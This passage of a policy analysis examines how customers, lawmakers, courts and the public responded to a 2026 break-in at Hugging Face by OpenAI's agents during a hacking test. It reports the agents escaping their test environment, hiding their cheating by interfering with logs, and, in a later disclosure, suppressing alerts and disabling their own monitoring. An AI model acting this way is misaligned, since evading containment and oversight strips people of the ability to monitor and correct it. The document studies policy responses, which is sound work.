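Spending data offer some indirect evidence about customers. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' use of AI falls sharply at weekends, as their other spending does. If agents were doing a growing share of the work without supervision, weekend use should have risen, so firms seem to keep people in charge of most AI work. They were already doing so before July, so this is not a response to the break-in.

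The Instagram hijackings through Meta's support chatbot gave other companies with customer service chatbots a reason to hesitate. Yet Kharazian found that customer service and support teams' share of firms' AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because they were paying for chatbots. Some of these firms may have checked more carefully than Meta did before letting a chatbot reset passwords, but the spending data can't show whether they did.

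Firms also restrict AI for reasons unrelated to security. Some businesses told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for all staff to save money. If a survey asked only whether a company had limited its employees' access to the most capable models, these businesses would say yes, and an analyst might wrongly attribute the limits to a security incident.

Changes in contracts and insurance are also hard to attribute to incidents. Customers were arguing about Anthropic's data storage terms in summer 2026, but those terms came with a new product, not an incident. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from business policies. An insurer that added such an exclusion in autumn 2026 might have been reacting to OpenAI's agents or carrying out a plan from the year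 before.

### Why OpenAI's flat revenue proves little

In December 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stopped growing. It was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, describes several possible reasons but does not include the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Someone could still easily claim that sales stalled because the attack made customers lose confidence.

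The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters. The third quarter included the break-in and most of the damaging disclosures. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimates that revenue rose by 13.4% in the four weeks from August 27, the day after the METR report, but by only 1.9% from October 2 to November 25. The exact percentages are doubtful, because TickerTrends sells such estimates and its total for late November is about $6 billion higher than the Journal's. But both accounts put the stall in autumn, more than two months after OpenAI's admission.

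Other explanations also need to fit the timing. The Journal's report partly attributes the slowdown to GPT-6.2's poor reception, but OpenAI released that model in November, so it can't explain a slow October. Google's popular Neon model came out in late November. Amazon's new model came out in December, too late to have contributed.

Falling prices fit the stall better than distrust of OpenAI does. In early October, Kharazian (2026) argued in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper models were pushing AI spending down. A month later he reported that the average price of processing a given amount of text had dropped by 21% in a month. After a drop that size, customers would have to use 27% more AI (1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27) to keep revenue flat. In October, Ramp customers' spending on usage grew by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If distrust of OpenAI had caused the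 stall, Anthropic's sales should have grown faster than OpenAI's.

An effect could still appear later, because a firm that lost confidence in August may have had to keep paying until its contract ended. Since 1% of businesses account for 80% of what firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic, a few large customers could also change the total on their own.

Average use per user can also rise when people stop using a product. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) covers OpenAI's own finding that requests per active business user rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level between April and November. But suppose 70 users send 20 requests a week and another 30 send two, for an average of 14.6. If the 30 light users leave, the average rises to 20, about 1.4 times as high, although nobody is using the product more.

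OpenAI could test for an effect with records of individual customers, because many firms sign annual contracts and chose their renewal dates long before the break-in. Suppose 91% of customers whose contracts expired in the three weeks before July 21 renewed them, compared with 85% of those whose contracts expired in the three weeks after. The two groups should be similar, so differences between customers probably wouldn't explain the gap. If renewals had also fallen by two points at that time of year in 2025, about four of the six points would remain unexplained. Other news from the same weeks could still account for some of that drop.

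The records would also show whether customers who left switched to a rival or stopped using AI, and whether those who stayed reduced their agents' access. OpenAI could compare the 100 or more organizations it had warned about its agents' activity with similar customers it had not warned. The company plans to go public in 2027 and will then have to publish audited revenue, but not individual customers' histories.

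## Do incidents lead to new laws and enforcement?

A firm that changes nothing after an AI incident may still have to change later if a legislature or court requires it. A government "response" to an incident can mean any of five things: officials make statements, including written demands for answers; committees hold hearings; legislators introduce bills; a legislature enacts a bill or an agency adopts a binding rule; or prosecutors, regulators or private groups enforce a law, which may be new or centuries old.

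These steps can come in a different order. After OpenAI's admission in July 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill within two days, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing ten weeks later, and California sued without waiting for a new law.

### How rarely early AI policy mentioned incidents

The US government used to pay less attention to AI incidents. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) recorded which events were mentioned in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 (about 2,300 pages) that the federal government had listed as its key strategic documents on AI. Forty documents mentioned at least one event that he calls traditional, such as a technical advance, a computer's success at a game or a military development abroad. Only ten mentioned a protest, a scandal or a disaster. Nearly 96% of the events mentioned were traditional.

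AI systems failed many times in those years. Facial recognition led to wrongful arrests, hiring algorithms discriminated against women, and self-driving cars crashed. Very few of these cases appeared in the documents.

The 96% partly reflects Schiff's definition, which covers gradual developments as well as the sudden, harmful events that Birkland had in mind. Gradual developments are mostly traditional. This problem doesn't affect the finding that only ten of 63 documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. But nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, and Schiff notes that agencies may discuss such events less than legislators do. He also did all the coding himself, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the events the same way.

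### Letters and a hearing

On August 10, 2026, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their agents had escaped from test environments and who had been monitoring them. The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures and the one to Anthropic had 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The signatories also called for hearings, which they could not schedule themselves because Republicans controlled the House.

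Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on homeland security, sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the break-in in September, as LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI told reporters that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

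METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at the hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that criminal hacking statutes usually require proof that someone intended the crime. If nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, prosecutors may have no one to convict. Civil law is more flexible, because a company can owe damages for negligence, and federal and state laws already ban unfair or deceptive business practices. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability for cases where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm no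 matter how careful it was.

Hawley used the hearing to promote his own bill, which he had announced the day before. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

### The draft of July 13

The break-in may not have prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, and Lieu cited the break-in as a reason to pass it. But the draft that Lieu posted on his website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), has a printed date of July 13, eight days before the admission.

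Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* pointed out this chronology. The other main House bills on advanced AI also began before the public knew about OpenAI's agents:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have published a draft law on advanced AI |
| June 23 | Date on Moran's draft AI Incident Reporting Act |
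| July 13 | Date on the AI Kill Switch draft |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unidentified agent |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| July 22 | Date on the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June 4 draft |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |

On July 13 even OpenAI did not know that its models were responsible, so Lieu's staff could not have written the draft in response.

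The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their systems, and to report certain incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

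The early date helps explain why the bill might not cover the break-in that drew attention to it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* reports this limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to customers, but one of the models involved was unreleased.

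A government lawyer could reply that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good argument too. Someone writing a bill in response to the break-in would probably have settled whether the exemption still applies after an escape, but Lieu and Moran introduced theirs with the exemption still in it.

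So the break-in gave the sponsors an example that reporters already wanted to write about, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, but it did not create this proposal. It may also have led them to introduce the bill sooner, though no public record shows when they had planned to. Earlier events could have prompted the draft. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu also cited recent White House restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's advanced models over possible security risks.

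### Bills that followed the news

Other proposals appeared only after the break-in. On September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for using AI agents securely. Organizations would keep a current inventory of their agents and logs that reveal any tampering.

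These standards would be voluntary for most organizations. They deal mainly with companies that use agents, although the July break-in happened at a company that develops them. A firm could follow every standard and still be unable to stop another company's agents from attacking it, though better logs might help it work out what had happened. The Kill Switch Act, written before the break-in was public, would give the government much more power.

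An incident can also change an existing bill. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* describes an attempt by Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to add explicit rules on how developers must contain their models during testing. The bill already provided for independent safety evaluations and incident reports, but its sponsors had largely taken containment for granted. Subramanyam's proposal is better evidence of the incident's influence than the introduction of the Kill Switch Act, because it addresses the specific failure that OpenAI admitted.

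The number of bills is less informative. By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). That total can't show an increase without a count for the months before July, and it includes bills to help the industry grow, which don't suggest alarm.

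Other news also prompted lawmakers to act. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that their main motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to develop self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. The break-in may have contributed by making senators more willing to listen to Coxon.

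### What had become law by December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law in response to the break-in. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress began in January. Instead of binding rules, the White House had a document that AI executives signed on September 29, committing their companies to certain safety values. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

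California had gone further, with Governor Gavin Newsom signing two AI safety bills by mid-September. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new advanced models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering the audits the law covers. Neither law will fully affect companies for some time, because the state has until January 2028 to designate the organizations and until January 2029 to open the register.

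Legislators introduced both bills in February 2025, so the bills did not originate with the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. News of the break-in may have won them votes. But even without it, members would have had to pass the bills by August 31, 2026, when the two-year session ended, or start again.

### Three state laws that began earlier

Single incidents also played little part in three other state laws on advanced AI. One is California's SB 53, which JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a system for reporting harmful events, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September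 2025.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed it in December, a month after Anthropic's report on hackers who used Claude. The report could have affected the governor's decision but not the legislature's vote.

Illinois legislators had very probably passed SB 315 before anyone knew of the break-in, because they normally finish their regular session by the end of May. The governor signed the bill in July 2026, the month of the break-in, so the dates alone could mislead someone into thinking the attack prompted the law.

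These laws require companies to report future incidents to officials. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that from January 2027 New York will require large developers to report within 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

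It isn't clear that California's rule covered the Hugging Face break-in. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which fits Painter's testimony about the logs. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so lawyers could disagree about whether that exclusion applies.

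*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would remove part of this doubt. Its list of critical safety incidents closely follows California's, but it counts any loss of control of a covered model, even if no one is hurt. The text is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's admission. The timing suggests that the sponsors may have broadened the definition because of the break-in, but checking this would require a comparison with the June draft.

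A state's politics and wealth may predict new AI laws better than incidents do. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 AI bills in the 50 states. Legislative activity was high in states that combined a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and in states that combined high income with a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois had both combinations. The study did not test whether incidents matter, so it doesn't rule out an effect. But if these three states pass more AI laws in 2027, their politics could plausibly explain it without the incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment.

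### Lawsuits under existing law

Enforcement began before any new law because plaintiffs could sue under existing ones. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and asked for no money. Liu, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

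California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took longer to act but has more power. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a formal investigation into the break-in, announced in August, and a subpoena that Bonta served on OpenAI at the end of September. He sued on November 16, 118 days after OpenAI's admission.

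The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes the company a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If he wins, the order could restrict OpenAI much as a regulation would, but would bind only that company.

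OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and pointed to its technical reports and new safeguards. Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A court will have to decide whether it was, and cases like this can take years.

The link between incident and response is clearer here than for any of the bills, because the investigation was about the break-in from the start. But Bonta's complaint also uses OpenAI's later disclosures as evidence, citing its October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable their own monitoring. If other developers conclude that candid reports help people sue them, they may publish less, and the public would hear about fewer incidents.

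### Faster responses: Cruise and Australia

California has acted much faster when a regulator already had the power to stop a company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On October 24, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless cars, with immediate effect. The department considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had not at first shown officials video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

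The Cruise crash seriously injured someone and was an AI failure, not a security incident, but the main difference from the OpenAI case was probably legal. Cruise needed a permit to put driverless cars on public roads, and existing rules let the department withdraw it. OpenAI needed no permit to test how well its models could hack, so no agency could suspend one.

The suspension was also limited to Cruise. Waymo, its main rival, kept its permits and continued to carry passengers. The incident contributed to General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

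Australia's government moved quickly to plan new powers after it learned of the Medicare portal breach in September 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the breach's direct effects minor but called it "completely unacceptable". According to the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the government had decided by November 10 to create an AI regulator.

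In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped that approach and relied mainly on existing laws. Less than a year later, and within two months of the public learning about the breach, the government wanted a regulator. As in the United States, it could draw on older proposals. But the Australian case is stronger evidence that an incident influenced policy, because the government moved away from an approach it had recently chosen.

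Australia may have moved faster than Washington for several reasons. The agent had entered the government's own system, part of a service that most Australians use, and OpenAI did not tell officials for months. An Australian prime minister also usually leads a majority in the lower house, whereas in the United States either chamber of Congress can reject a bill and the president can veto it. But Australia has so far only announced a plan to create a regulator, which still needs staff and legal powers.

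### What stood in the way in Washington

In the United States, competition with China was the most common argument against strict rules at the September 30 hearing. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that if American companies paused, China would not. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, also worried about putting American companies at a disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. His point weakens the assumption that China would have no rules, but it doesn't show that Chinese rules would slow development as much as American rules would.

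The argument also applies to some proposals more than others. A mandatory pause could make American companies lose their lead, but a duty to report a break-in within 15 days would barely slow them down. Hawley's liability bill falls in between, because a company that has to pay for reckless design might spend longer on testing.

President Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle, because he can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that hinder American leadership in AI. In the fall of 2026 he said he didn't mind guardrails, but on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

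In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push the next Congress toward lighter rules. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors limited government and would welcome that result. Still, lawmakers who want the president to sign their bills have a reason to propose less regulation.

Companies lobby for some laws and against others. In September OpenAI urged members of Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, although Alex Bores says it had fought audit bills in the states. These positions can be consistent, because a federal law may replace state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If it had passed in that form, the main result of the break-in might have been a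 national standard that stopped other states from copying Illinois's audits.

That part of the bill has since changed. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan published a summary on November 19 of a revised version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but the text had not yet appeared. The revision came two weeks after voters gave Democrats control of the next House, which probably explains the change better than a break-in four months earlier.

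Some companies want more rules for their customers. Supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell security products. A company that has to list its AI agents and keep tamper-proof logs may need to buy software to do it.

The midterm elections also left Congress little time to legislate. OpenAI's admission came less than four months before the vote, and METR's report about 700 attacking agents came only ten weeks before it. By September 16, the window to act before the vote was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). That same day, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but no quick path to a law.

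Any bill that Congress hasn't passed expires when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Lieu will then be fourth in the House Democratic leadership, which will help set the majority's agenda. He is already drafting another bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. Before the election, House Democrats were also preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power. If they create it, the committee could require Altman to appear even if he declines an invitation.

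## Does attention to incidents reduce or strengthen concern about severe risks?

Representative Ted Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, as a reason to pass a kill switch law, treating it as a warning of something much worse. Voters may instead decide that AI's real problems are leaked files and badly run tests, and worry less about severe risks, meaning harms on the scale of mass casualties, loss of human control or human extinction. That would be crowding out, in which attention to one risk reduces concern about another.

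### Who is distracting whom

Some people who fear severe risks think that attention to everyday AI failures hinders efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has complained that smaller present-day issues derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. People who have seen a chatbot invent a court case may find it hard to believe that similar systems could escape human control. Governments may also fix the smaller problems and stop there. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) favors campaigning on present harms, but it also warns that such campaigns could stall at measures like parental controls for chatbots, which calm the public without preparing anyone for a catastrophe.

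The opposite complaint, that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms, is more common. *Big bang, low bar* describes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists this "distraction argument" among the three most popular objections to concern about extinction.

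Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that headlines about AI "going rogue" in the Hugging Face break-in obscured a simpler explanation. She said OpenAI had trained its agents to attack software, set them an impossible task, and put them in a poorly secured environment that nobody was monitoring. She thinks the "rogue" story benefits the company because it shifts the blame to the models and makes them sound powerful. She said a security researcher whose homemade worm escaped onto the internet would be in a lot of trouble.

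Khlaaf also rejected a widely repeated remark by Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's report, that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf said METR was speculating about the agents' intentions because it had seen their messages and written reasoning but not the system logs.

Research on brands cited by Longoni and colleagues found that people were more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm had caused the harm, which supports Khlaaf's point about blame. Yet California's attorney general sued OpenAI over missing safeguards despite the "rogue" story. In a September Quinnipiac poll, more Americans feared human misuse of AI than autonomous agents. Khlaaf also wants mandatory audits by independent inspectors, as in aviation and nuclear power, and some of the state legislators who called the break-in a warning shot had already sponsored an audit law. People can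 therefore disagree about whether the agents had intentions and still want many of the same rules.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that worries about AI usually reinforce one another. He says that learning about a new danger from AI doesn't typically make its other dangers seem less frightening, and often makes them seem more so. He makes an exception for politics, where an opponent can attack the weakest item on a list of concerns and ignore the rest. He also thinks that campaigns about AI bias and similar issues made the Trump administration hostile to the word "safety", which made officials less willing to listen to warnings about extinction.

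### The finite pool of worry

The distraction arguments assume that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. Psychologists call this the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis and have tested it on other risks. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, the psychologist Elke Weber used it to explain why Americans' concern about climate change dipped after the September 11 attacks in 2001 and again during the 2008 financial crisis.

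Early studies seemed to agree. Grist (2010) reported on research that found Google searches for global warming fell as unemployment rose. In California counties where unemployment had risen, fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue.

But a ranking can change without anyone worrying less. Suppose a woman rates her worry about the climate at 8 out of 10 and about her job at 5. Her employer announces layoffs, and her worry about her job rises to 9. She now names the economy as the most important issue, although her worry about the climate is still 8.

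During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in Britain tweeted less about climate change but still thought it was serious. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%.

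Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern in data from the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They conclude that attention may be finite, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

Some people who have lived through one disaster worry more about others. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analyzed a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The survey took place only once, so it can't establish that the war caused the difference. Anxious people may give high answers to both questions.

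Other results favor the hypothesis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and an experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policies. Overall, though, researchers have found crowding out more consistently in what people talk about than in what they worry about.

People may be more likely to connect an AI break-in with an AI catastrophe than a pandemic with climate change, because the first two both involve AI. An earlier analysis, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), found that news coverage of COVID-19 rose together with coverage of unemployment and the economy, which the pandemic affected directly, while coverage of climate change and terrorism fell. News of an AI break-in might similarly draw attention to other AI risks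 and away from unrelated ones such as hurricanes. This is only an analogy, and the main experiments on AI tested something else.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

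Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, another read about its present harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

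Participants then rated statements about AI's benefits, its existential risks, and its present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The published analysis focuses on three ratings: whether AI was capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

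| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
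| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative, and its *p*-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third experiment did not reproduce that negative result. Its unadjusted *p*-value for impact was 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.15 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a true fall of 0.42 would be surprising.

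The two results conflict, and half of the participants in the second experiment were British, so the headlines may have affected people in the two countries differently. Hoes describes the findings more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems.

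Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. A broader YouGov survey found a similar order, with 84% of Americans concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41% concerned that a technology would end the human race. At least 25% must have had both concerns, because only 16% were not concerned about misinformation. That 25% is most of the people who were concerned about extinction.

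Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the argument in Nature's editorial, at least as it applies to individual opinion. None of the published comparisons tests whether news of present failures reduces concern about severe risks, and the effect need not be the same in both directions. A warning about extinction gives people no reason to doubt that chatbots spread misinformation, but a break-in is evidence about severe risks, and people can interpret it in opposite ways. Some may notice that OpenAI's agents escaped from its control, while others may notice that the agents then did nothing worse than take some credentials and data.

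### Two tests of campaign messages

Campaigners have studied something closer to the missing question, though mainly to find out what persuades people. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, want the public to demand rules that would reduce AI risks, including extinction. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

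Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of 18 messages chosen at random. They picked the most and least compelling of the four, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but the detailed results show exceptions, such as people aged 18 to 24, among whom it came fourth of six.

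This method only ranks messages against each other, so the rank of a message about extinction does not show how many people it persuades. The test also did not measure whether reading about jobs changed anyone's concern about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches, which bear more directly on the question. They connect a small peak in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025 with a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide, which followed news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. If they are right, reports of a present harm led some people to look up a severe risk. But the connection is doubtful, because they date the extinction peak to mid-August and the suicide stories to late August, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in early August could also explain the peak.

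The other test used the Hugging Face break-in itself. Engagious, a company that tests messages for clients, was looking for a persuasive case for AI safety rules. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants move a control up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

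In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make severe risks believable. The warnings convinced liberals more than conservatives. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced them with an account of the break-in. The new script began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the break-in, and then described future catastrophes and proposed rules. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified.

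Engagious's focus groups are the most direct sign that an incident can strengthen concern about severe risks, but they can't show how large the effect is. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber. Focus group participants may also influence one another, and the organizers choose them by politics and sex, so they don't represent the country.

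Focus groups are also too small to reliably show whether one script is more convincing than another. Engagious does not give the number of participants, but if each round had 40 and half found the first script convincing, the margin of error for the difference between rounds would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/40), or about 22 percentage points, even with random samples. A 20-point rise, to 70% for the second script, could therefore still be due to chance.

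The participants also heard a milder account than the public has now, because METR's report on the number of agents involved came out six days after the last session. In the first round, people supported the six proposed rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so campaigners who only want rules may not need to change anyone's mind about severe risks.

### News space, legislative time and money

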